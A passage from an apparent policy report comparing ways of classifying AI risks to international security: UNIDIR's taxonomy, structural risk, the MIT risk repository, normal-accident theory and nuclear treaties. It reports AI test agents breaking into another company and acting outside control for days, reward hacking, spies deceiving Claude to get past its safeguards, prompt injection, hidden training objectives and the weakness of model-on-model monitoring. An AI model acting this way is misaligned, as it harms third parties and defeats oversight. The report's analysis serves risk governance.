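Human–machine interaction risks arise when people trust a system too much or too little. Puscas's main military example is the Patriot shootings of 2003, and she writes that the causes did not include a failure of the system itself. That is hard to reconcile with the British inquiry, which partly blamed the Patriot's classification criteria. She also notes that people had spotted the danger of misclassification during operational training but nobody had corrected it. The shootings therefore also belong in the safety category.

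### The drone at the border

Puscas illustrates a safety risk with an invented incident, whose technical parts she took from published research:

1. A state sends a surveillance drone to track movement along the border of a highly contested region.
2. The drone has AI guidance as well as satellite navigation, because an enemy could jam the satellite signal or fake it.
3. Engineers have trained the guidance on footage from the drone's own camera and from simulated flights.
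4. The real landscape is a clutter of mountains, lakes and settlements. At the border the computer vision fails.
5. The drone flies into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension.
6. The neighbour takes this for a provocation or an attack, and may respond with force at once.

The designers added the AI guidance to protect the drone from attack, but the guidance became its weakness. A measure that reduces one risk can easily create another, which is a good reason to list safety and security risks together.

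The neighbour sees only a foreign military drone on the wrong side of the border. A navigation fault, interference by a third party and a deliberate probe of its defences could look the same on radar. An innocent explanation is harder to believe when tensions are high, because states probe each other more at such times. As with the Hugging Face break-in, early notice would help. The drone's owner could tell its neighbour beforehand that it was flying AI-guided drones in the area and explain how to report a stray one.

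### Risks to global security

The rest of the taxonomy covers risks AI might pose to the world outside the system. Puscas divides them into miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

Under miscalculation, she discussed the use of AI in intelligence and forecasting. She expected that language models would write intelligence reports. Drawing on an interview with the escalation researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg, she suggested that a report for senior leaders might need to disclose whether AI had written it. She made this suggestion more than two years before the false report about the Chinese ship, where such a label might have helped.

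Escalation can be intentional or unintentional. Puscas divides unintentional escalation into accidents, such as a misdirected weapon, and deliberate acts that cross a line the other side takes more seriously than expected. The drone's flight would be an accident. A state that fired warning shots at the drone, thinking this a mild response, might escalate in the second way.

She also points out, as some reassurance, that accidental wars have been fairly rare because leaders in a crisis have usually looked for a way out. Automated systems would not necessarily avoid escalation, and if two systems reacted to each other within seconds, leaders might have no time to intervene.

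Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of AI that helps people make or use them. Puscas includes chemical and biological weapons, malicious software and autonomous weapons in this category. AI software is hard to control because anyone who has a copy can adapt it cheaply, whereas each new missile has to be built.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

The classification has no separate category for misuse. Puscas discusses most of it under proliferation, including people who might use AI to design toxic molecules or write malware. She discusses some under escalation, with examples such as forged videos and a state trying to sway an opponent's domestic debate during a nuclear crisis.

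She also uses "misuse" for mistakes by operators. In the chapter on human–machine interaction, "misuses" result from poor training or misplaced trust, and can happen even when the system works perfectly. When she writes that misuses or failures of AI could cause grave errors in intelligence reporting, "misuses" could mean either operator mistakes or deliberate abuse. These are very different problems for a negotiator, because better training might help an analyst who believes a chatbot too readily but would make a spy more effective.

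Espionage also fits awkwardly under proliferation. The group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations in 2025 spread no weapon, and if it did work for the Chinese state, its country already had plenty of capable hackers. AI let the group operate on a larger scale. The students and criminals who later used similar methods fit the category much better, since they gained an ability that few people like them had before.

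### Causes against effects

One half of the taxonomy (safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction) consists mainly of causes of problems, and the other half (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation) mainly of effects. The border drone is therefore both a safety risk and an escalation risk. The attack on the buses falls into at least three of the six categories, because it involves an altered dataset, operators who trust a machine's high-confidence output, and an escalating conflict.

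Puscas acknowledges that the risks are connected, and overlap does little harm in a list meant to start a discussion, but it causes problems when someone wants to count or compare incidents. If ten drones strayed like the one in her example, each would be counted under both safety and escalation, and adding up the categories would give twenty incidents instead of ten.

A table avoids this by putting causes and effects on separate axes. In the table below, the columns are her three effects. The rows are her three causes, with user error standing for human–machine interaction, plus a fourth row for misuse. Entries in italics are possible or invented; the others happened.

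| Cause | Miscalculation | Escalation | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety failure | Chinese ship: officers planned a boarding on a false report. *Hugging Face: a foreign victim suspects a state* | *Chinese ship: a dispute after the boarding. Border drone: the neighbour opens fire* | – |
| User error | Chinese ship, if the analyst skipped a required check | *Chinese ship, as above* | – |
| Attack on an AI system | *Data and suppliers: officials rely on answers that someone has manipulated* | *Buses: a strike on civilians widens the war* | *Data and suppliers: a thief copies a model's weights* |
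| Misuse | *Claude espionage: a victim blames the wrong government* | *Claude espionage: a victim retaliates* | Claude espionage: criminals and a lone activist adopt the method |

An incident can move along its row, because a misreading often comes before an escalation. The ship incident reached miscalculation but went no further. It appears in two rows because the chatbot's error and the analyst's possible carelessness may both have contributed. Someone counting incidents would have to choose one as the main cause.

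The rows and columns need different remedies. Developers and trainers can address the causes in the rows by testing systems better, strengthening defences against attack and teaching users to be more careful. Diplomats can work on the risks in the columns without first knowing the cause. A government that finds a foreign drone overhead, or an unknown intruder in its network, knows which of these risks it may face long before it knows the cause, and a direct line to the other government is useful in either case.

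Most of the entries are in italics. The four cases are good evidence that AI systems fail, that people can manipulate them and that spies use them, but much weaker evidence of how this affects relations between states. Puscas similarly acknowledged in 2023 that some of the worst scenarios were still partly speculative.

The table also has gaps. It has no column for making misuse possible, which was the immediate effect of the spies' deception of Claude. It has no row for structural risk, because no single failure or hostile act causes that risk. Puscas discusses the race between states for AI under miscalculation, which is a reasonable place for the race's effects but explains little about its causes.

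### What the 2023 taxonomy missed about agents

The study came out less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Puscas listed reward hacking among the safety failures, and OpenAI later blamed it for much of its agents' behaviour. Her example was a truck-counting system that only wastes time, which is less serious than OpenAI's agents breaking into another company.

In her taxonomy, hacking is something hostile people do, either to an AI system or with its help. In a serious intrusion at Hugging Face, AI was not the target, and nobody had chosen to use it as a weapon. The intrusion fits the taxonomy as a safety failure, but the advice under "safety" is mostly about brittle algorithms and badly specified goals, with very little on how to remove a persistent intruder.

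The chapter on human–machine interaction is similarly limited. It deals with operators who watch a screen and may be bored, overloaded or too trusting. OpenAI's agents were coordinating among themselves, and a more sceptical operator would have made little difference without an alert from a monitor.

Puscas's discussion of escalation best describes what OpenAI's agents did, although she was writing about weapons. She warns that an AI system might take actions that are not malfunctions but differ greatly from what a commander would have chosen.

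Later writers have treated the risks of agents separately. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) distinguishes existing risks that agents amplify from risks that are specific to agents. Claude's work for the spies in 2025 amplified an existing risk, since people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate for a risk specific to agents.

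### What governments said they would accept

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), from the second phase of the UNIDIR project, kept the six risk categories and considered what states might do about them. Puscas divided the options into actions to take, such as sharing information or naming contact points, and restraints, such as limits on certain activities. States have historically agreed to limits less often in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones.

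In late May 2024 she presented ten proposals to delegates from all the UN's regional groups. They scored each option from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the average scores:

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
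| Bring experts together on proliferation and deliberate misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international body or forum for safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

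The delegates seem to have objected mainly to new institutions and firm commitments, and Puscas reads the scores in much the same way. Talks on misuse scored higher than talks on safety standards, but this does not show that governments would rather discuss other people's misuse than their own faulty systems, because the delegates were just as willing to share their testing practices. The differences are small, and Puscas warned that a larger group of states might have answered differently.

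The proposal on misuse refers to "deliberate misuse", which removes the ambiguity of the 2023 text, at least in that place.

Puscas mentions a reporting mechanism or database as a possible starting point, but none of the ten proposals was simply to report AI incidents to other governments. Some delegates also suggested having a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. This might have been more useful than another national strategy in the cases of the ship, the drone and the Hugging Face break-in.

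### The institute's work since 2024

UNIDIR returned to the classification in July 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), which groups the problems as technological; security; and legal, policy and ethical. The technological group includes the earlier categories of safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction. The security group covers escalation, an arms race, the spread of AI to armed groups, and disinformation. The new classification removes the separate heading for miscalculation and adds one for law, which covers questions such as who is responsible when a targeting system errs.

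The revised classification is still ambiguous about misuse. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the category "misuse or misunderstanding" for operators who misuse an AI system's output "intentionally or unintentionally", and they class both as technology risks. They list hostile use by armed groups separately, as a security risk. They describe AI agents as a prospect "on the horizon" that makes runaway clashes between automated systems more plausible, and within a year agents had broken into Hugging Face.

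The new version is also narrower. The 2023 and 2024 project covered AI and international security in general, while the 2025 road map concerns AI in the military domain. The road map would cover the false report about the Chinese ship, but not a break-in by a private company's test agents, even if the victim were a foreign ministry.

Its proposals fit the cases better than the 2024 proposals do. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states notify each other of certain exercises and deployments involving AI, which is roughly what the drone's neighbour needed. They also propose a mechanism for reporting incidents and near-misses so that states can learn from them together. The ship incident would be an obvious one to report, although the American government has not confirmed that it happened.

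Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that such reporting would be patchy. Its parties are supposed to exchange information every year on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks. Puscas found that few do so consistently, mostly because they are unwilling and partly because they lack trained staff. Some file incorrect forms because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Another government that spots the error may suspect concealment, so a careless report on an AI incident could create the mistrust that reporting was meant to prevent.

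In 2026 the institute turned to putting principles into practice. Its staff led discussions on how to do so at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February, according to UNIDIR (2026). That month it also published *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), which draws on five regional consultations held in 2025. The UN Secretary-General has asked the advisory board that oversees the institute to study confidence-building measures during 2026 and 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The study covers international security and disarmament as a whole, so AI is at most one part of it.

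## Accident, misuse and structure in security studies

Half of Puscas's taxonomy for the UN disarmament institute sorts AI risks by technical cause. Many security researchers instead sort them by whether someone intended the harm. This is simpler, but it has no obvious category for a war that nobody wanted and that wasn't started by a faulty machine.

### Intent as the dividing line

The division by intent owes much to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which 26 researchers wrote after a workshop in Oxford. They noted that AI safety research studied unintended harm, and that nobody had yet comprehensively surveyed intentional harm. They therefore considered only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises another party's AI system, to undermine somebody's security.

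That definition puts misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems in one class. It suits an analyst who wants to know which hostile actors pose a threat. It is less useful to an engineer, who can repair a poisoned model but has nothing to repair in a misused voice cloner that works as designed.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were more precise and harder to attribute. The forecast has held up well. For example, students and a lone activist were soon using the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign.

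They left out dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competitors neglecting safety to get ahead of each other, or conflicts escalating out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond their scope. Research on accidents did not obviously cover them either, since every system involved might work properly. Allan Dafoe, one of the 26 authors, took up the subject a year later.

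### Risks without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that "accident" and "misuse" both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when either a system misbehaved or a person abused it. Governments then concentrate on better engineering or on punishing the culprit, although they might have prevented the harm more easily at an earlier step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which considers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

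Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main international example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing them in a first strike. In a crisis it would then have a reason to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made war more likely without failing, without anyone misusing it and perhaps without playing any part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not say how plausible this was. They compared it with the theory, still disputed by historians, that railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely.

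Competition can also change how states use AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A rival could sincerely take the same position. If each then saw the other's preparations and assumed the worst, both might deploy weapons that neither fully trusted.

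Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest identifying structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one actor behaved better. A more careful analyst would not have sent out the false report about the Chinese ship. But the Pentagon was rolling out AI tools quickly without a common standard for checking their output, so someone else might well have made a similar mistake.

This test is a little too easy to pass. If ten laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one incident is 89 per cent. Making one laboratory perfectly safe reduces it only to 87 per cent, so the danger hardly changes even though the laboratories face no shared pressure. To show that the risk is structural, a researcher would also need evidence of such a pressure, for example documents showing that managers shortened safety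 tests to keep up with a rival.

### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to later findings that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

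The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published later in 2019, supports a longer chain of causes than either account. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The board also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's poor oversight of testing. The early commentators were therefore partly right about the software, but fixing it would have left the other problems in place.

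Arizona could have required every company on its roads to keep an emergency brake switched on, which would have removed the advantage of turning it off. No authority can impose such a rule on the United States and China. They would have to negotiate it, and each would want a way to check the other's compliance. This makes structural risk a more serious problem between states than within them.

Another objection is that "accident" seems too kind a word for harm that someone is to blame for but did not intend, such as harm caused by switching off a brake. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post by the AI researcher David Krueger, took him to mean that negligence falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", rather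 than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was at fault.

Shah's point applies to the Hugging Face break-in. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to keep testing after the warnings in May and June, but its staff decided to continue. A government that described the break-in only as structural would make it easier for the company to avoid responsibility.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

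In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They say these categories can overlap and do not cover every risk.

Bengio and colleagues' systemic category is narrower than structural risk in one respect, because it covers only risk from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. They discuss two examples, the labour market and people's ability to make their own choices. Nuclear deterrence and arms races have no section of their own, and the pressure on developers to put speed before safety appears in a later chapter on the difficulties of managing risk. They also warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so two negotiators could mean different things by it.

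Attacks on AI systems appear in two of the three categories. There is a short box in the section on cyberattacks, under malicious use, and another in the section on reliability, under malfunctions. Both discuss prompt injection, and the second refers readers back to the cyberattack section. The split is understandable, because a hostile person causes the attack but the harm comes from a system that fails. Still, an official responsible for protecting a government's models would have to piece the subject together from these boxes and a later section on safeguards.

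Someone with access to a model's development might train it to pursue a hidden objective. Researchers have done this with simple objectives in experiments, but they disagree about whether ordinary security measures would prevent it in practice. If those measures failed, a small group could secretly influence a model that several governments relied on.

The malfunction category includes failures of reliability and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as occurring when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. By this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face would be a failure of reliability rather than a loss of control, because although OpenAI's agents acted outside the company's control for days, the two companies stopped them without extreme cost.

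### Entity, intent and timing

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tries to combine the competing schemes. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and codes each one by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent and timing (before or after deployment). It also sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them fall under "privacy and security", a separate domain from "malicious actors and misuse".

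An earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which the team updated in 2025, shows how the two classifications relate. These are the results for five of the subdomains:

| Subdomain | Human cause | AI cause | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 77% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm using AI | 76% | 15% | 85% | 1% |
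| Lack of capability or robustness | 19% | 66% | 5% | 70% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 9% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68% | 11% | 42% | 42% |

The remaining risks in each row were ambiguous or had some other cause. The percentages reflect how the original authors described the risks and do not measure how often the risks occur.

Attacks on AI systems look much like the harmful use of AI in this table, because people usually cause both on purpose. An analyst therefore cannot separate them using the entity and intent codes alone, and also has to ask whether the AI system was the target or the tool. The competition row is evenly split between intentional and unintentional, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect, but it has only about 20 entries.

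The repository counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal may be the AI system's own. A coder would therefore probably classify the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, as caused by AI, intentional and before deployment. Fewer than 2 per cent of the risks in the 2025 version had that combination, so the earlier frameworks had rarely considered such a case. A diplomat who read "intentional" in an incident report might assume that a person had ordered the attack.

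Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to either a human or an AI system is a simplification. They put about a fifth of the risks they coded in an "other" category, for cases that were ambiguous or arose from the interaction of people and machines. The false report about the Chinese ship would fit there, since a chatbot made the error and an analyst passed it on. Autonomous weapons are also a borderline case. The repository lists them mainly under misuse because people decide to use them, but the 2025 version notes that they can also malfunction. A weapon that attacked the wrong country by mistake would be hard to classify.

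### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Security scholars debated accidents long before modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In it, he identified two dangerous properties of technical systems. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, in which one failure leads rapidly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both will eventually have a serious accident, however competent its staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

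The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm system also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it triggered the order to launch nuclear-armed fighter aircraft. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

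Nobody had attacked either base. The faulty wiring would have been a minor problem on most days, but it became dangerous because it connected a false alarm to nuclear weapons during a crisis. Normal accident theory therefore suggests that the danger of a flaw in an AI system depends partly on what the system is connected to. A mistaken warning is much less dangerous if it goes to an analyst with a day to check it than if it goes straight to missile crews. The danger would be greater still if the other side detected the crews' preparations and began its own.

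Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents despite doing dangerous work. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, trained constantly, kept backups and treated small errors as warnings. They also let junior staff stop an operation; on an American carrier, for example, even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing.

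Sagan doubted that most organisations learn so well, because people hide mistakes that might harm their careers and investigators find it convenient to blame an operator. La Porte answered that his group had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because Sagan can attribute a long safe record to luck and a high-reliability theorist can attribute an accident to poor management.

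They also disagree about how much backups help. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, the chance of a joint failure is

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059

or about once in 1,700 uses. A third safeguard with the same weakness would improve this only to about once in 2,000. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another should worry about this, since both may have the same blind spots.

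OpenAI's tests had many complex interactions, such as a software store that doubled as a message board. But the system was not very tightly coupled, because OpenAI had weeks of warning before the break-in. This supports the Berkeley group, whose ideal organisation would have stopped the tests in June. Sagan could reply that in real organisations, as at OpenAI, the people in charge often do not learn how serious a warning is.

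The theories also lead to different advice for governments. A follower of Perrow would assume that even a well-run foreign military will have accidents with AI, and would try to gain time. For example, a government could require a delay or a second source before a warning can trigger a response. Perrow thought that some systems, including nuclear weapons, were too dangerous to keep. A high-reliability theorist would want to know how well the other country's organisations are run and might share good practice with them. A government can do both, but only the extra time helps if a rival refuses to discuss its methods.

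### How a flaw becomes a security matter

Neither theory explains why a government treats one flaw as a national threat and leaves another to engineers. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone successfully presents it as one. A speaker with some authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, usually the state, and therefore requires setting aside normal rules. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker has securitised the issue. Under this theory, a securitised threat can still be real and accurately described.

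Using the vocabulary of security is not enough to securitise an issue. Arnold and Toner (2021) subtitled *AI Accidents* "An Emerging Threat" and warned about failures in power plants, financial markets and weapons, but they recommended ordinary measures such as research, testing standards and sharing information about accidents. Buzan and his colleagues would call this politicisation, which means making an issue a matter for normal public policy.

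The American government's treatment of Anthropic comes closer to securitisation. The government presented the company's influence over Claude as a danger to military operations and responded with a power meant for threats such as sabotage. It is less clear whether the audience accepted the claim, since two courts reached opposite rulings. Critics such as Thierry Balzacq have complained that the Copenhagen School says too little about who the audience is. In this dispute, the audience could be the judges, Congress, the contractors or the public.

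A technical flaw can also look like a foreign threat because of who made the product. For example, the American commerce secretary cited the tests showing that DeepSeek's agents were easily hijacked to warn against foreign AI. A government that sees such a flaw as a threat from China will tend to ban the model, while one that sees it as a software fault will also tell the developer, whose fix could protect users in every country. A ban may still be sensible for a defence ministry, but it leaves other users exposed, possibly including the ministry's own suppliers.

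Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2009 that cybersecurity gives technical experts unusual influence over what counts as a threat, because outsiders lack the knowledge to challenge them. AI developers have similar influence, and they also have a commercial interest in how governments see their competitors.

Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency measures escape normal scrutiny. That is a reasonable default for flaws in AI systems, but his securitization theory cannot show when an exception is justified. It explains how a claim about a threat gains acceptance, but deciding whether the claim is true still takes tests, incident records and intelligence.

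### Separate classes or one

One reason to treat accidents, attacks and misuse separately is that investigating them requires different evidence. Engineers can often reproduce an accident from logs and tests, whereas investigators of an attack or misuse also have to find out who did it and why. The remedies also differ. Better testing might make a chatbot invent fewer facts, but it does not deter an intelligence service. A developer should usually publicise a dangerous fault at once so that users can protect themselves, but may need to keep an exploitable weakness quiet until a fix is ready, because attackers read the same notices.

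Legal consequences also depend on the class of risk. A company may owe compensation for a careless accident, while the people behind an attack may face prosecution and the state that sent them may face countermeasures. Keeping the classes separate can also help diplomacy. American and Chinese engineers could exchange testing methods even while their governments accused each other of spying, but if the governments negotiated both subjects together, a dispute over spying could end the exchange.

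Treating the classes together makes most sense before anyone knows the cause of an incident, when the first response has to be the same for all of them, as it was at Hugging Face. The classes also share causes, since a laboratory that rushes a model to market may neglect both its reliability and its protection against attack. Separate teams may also overlook the side effects of each other's measures, such as the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigation. Among researchers, risks from competition received too little attention partly because neither the study of accidents nor the study of malicious use clearly included them.

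These arguments mostly apply at different times. Before an incident and in its first hours, governments and companies gain more from a joint approach, with one place to report trouble and no need to state its cause. Once investigators know what happened, they need the separate classes to decide who must repair the system, who should pay and whether anyone deserves punishment. Structural risk does not fit this timetable, because there may be no incident to report. Two states whose AI systems are shortening the time for decisions in a crisis would have to discuss the problem while the systems were still working.

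## How nuclear law separates accidents from hostile acts

Governments have long treated accidents and hostile acts separately for another dangerous technology, nuclear energy. One set of treaties and standards covers accidents, another covers theft and sabotage, and a third covers states that might secretly build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on all three.

### Safety, security and safeguards

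The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safety as operating properly, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the sites that hold it. The agency accepts that the two overlap. Safety covers harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so sabotage that releases radiation concerns both, while a theft of plutonium that exposes nobody to radiation concerns only security.

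Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material peacefully. The suspected wrongdoer is the government that holds the material. This term is ambiguous too. Inside the United States, it covers accounting for nuclear material and guarding it, according to the American nuclear regulator's glossary entry *Safeguards*.

In the terms this report uses for AI, nuclear safety deals with safety failures, nuclear security deals with attacks and with misuse by criminals, and safeguards deal with misuse by states.

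The separation between nuclear safety and nuclear security was partly unplanned. The IAEA developed its safety standards in four separate programmes, for installations, radiation protection, waste and transport, each with its own terms. Its security guidance began in 1975 with advice on guarding nuclear material, and widened after the agency adopted its first security plan in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. Its 2022 glossary was the first to cover both fields, and the agency called it "interim" because it had not yet reconciled all the terms.

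Politics also kept the law on accidents separate from the law on hostile acts. Radiation can drift across a border, so neighbouring countries have a strong claim to be told about an accident. But protecting a site from thieves involves guards, intelligence and secrets that governments seldom share.

### What each convention requires

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it took effect a month later, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Two other conventions complete the main set:

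| Convention | What triggers a duty | Who must hear about it | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification (1986) | An accident that may send a significant release of radioactive material into another state | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | No |
| Nuclear safety (1994) | A regular review meeting; within a country, an incident significant to safety | The other parties; the national regulator | No |
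| Physical protection (1979, amended 2005) | Theft, sabotage or a credible threat of either | States that appear to be concerned or are likely to be affected; the IAEA "where appropriate" | Yes |

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a government to report accidents at private companies' facilities as well as its own, and to keep a contact point available at all times. The government must report the "assumed or established cause", but does not have to know it before giving the first warning. The duty doesn't cover accidents whose effects stay within the country or accidents involving nuclear weapons. States may report weapons accidents voluntarily, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1971 to notify each other of some of them.

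The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) works much more slowly. It covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Governments report on how they have met their obligations and answer one another's questions at meetings no more than three years apart. They publish a summary but keep the debates confidential. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator must first tell its own regulator. The convention also requires governments to see that important lessons reach operators and regulators elsewhere, but sets no deadline.

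The physical protection convention originally dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* extended it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, and defined sabotage as a "deliberate act" that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. The amendment took effect only in May 2016 (Government of Canada, 2016). It excludes military material and the facilities that contain it.

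The duty to warn other states is stronger after an accident than after sabotage. After an accident that may affect its neighbours, a government must notify them "forthwith". After sabotage, it must take "appropriate steps" to inform them as soon as possible if "in its view" radiation is likely to reach them. It may also withhold any information that would jeopardise its security.

Suppose the cooling system fails at a reactor near a border, and nobody yet knows whether a pump broke or a hacker stopped it. If radiation may cross the border, the government should warn its neighbours at once, before it has found the cause. It could try to argue that sabotage is not an "accident", a word the 1986 convention does not define, but the amended convention would then impose a similar duty. If the radiation stays inside the plant, the neighbours may hear nothing about the hacker, even if they run the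 same equipment, unless the government learns of a credible threat to their own reactors.

### The seven-level event scale

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a scale to help officials explain to the public how serious a nuclear event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider the radiation that reached people or the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the safety measures that failed, even if nobody was hurt. If only safety measures failed, the event can be rated no higher than level 3.

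The rating can take weeks to settle. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to level 7 a month later. Level 7 also has no upper limit, so it covers both Fukushima and Chernobyl, although Japanese officials estimated at the time that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

The scale leaves out military events and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation, but it can cover a theft. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. The event is rated level 5 because of the contamination. It would have had no rating if the scavengers had spread the same material to kill people.

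A similar scale for AI would be somewhat useful for near misses. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship harmed nobody, but several checks had failed by the time officials stopped it, and a score would record those failures. The scale would not cover the espionage campaign run through Claude, because that was a hostile act. For the Hugging Face break-in, officials would have had to wait about a week to learn whether the scale applied. A scale that ignored intent and measured only harm would avoid this delay.

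### Openness against secrecy

As with AI, news of a nuclear fault can help attackers as well as operators. Operators and potential saboteurs both learned from the Fukushima accident that losing power and cooling for long enough can melt several reactor cores. Preventing accidents and preventing hostile acts also conflict in everyday matters. Firefighters can see from a warning sign on a lorry that the cargo is radioactive, but so can a thief, and a locked door that delays an intruder can also delay an evacuation.

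The nuclear conventions separate accidents from hostile acts mostly by letting governments keep security information secret. Parties to the safety convention may protect information about national security and the physical protection of their plants. Under the amended physical protection convention, states are to set rules for keeping sensitive details confidential. Secrecy is sensible for the position of guards and cameras, but a government embarrassed by a fault can also use it as an excuse to withhold information by calling the fault a security matter.

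The IAEA has one department for both safety and security, and a joint group decides which of its committees should review each draft standard. Under the agency's safety principles, designers should plan both kinds of protection together so that neither weakens the other. The glossary lists places where the two meet, such as plant design, access controls and emergency plans. Some measures serve both aims, such as well-protected backup power, which helps against both floods and sabotage. Yet Qi and colleagues report that in 2023 the agency was still suggesting that the safety and security communities would benefit from sharing more knowledge.

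AI developers face an extra difficulty because they cannot make users install a fix once those users have downloaded a model. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready therefore does not solve the problem.

### When rivals shared nuclear safety technology

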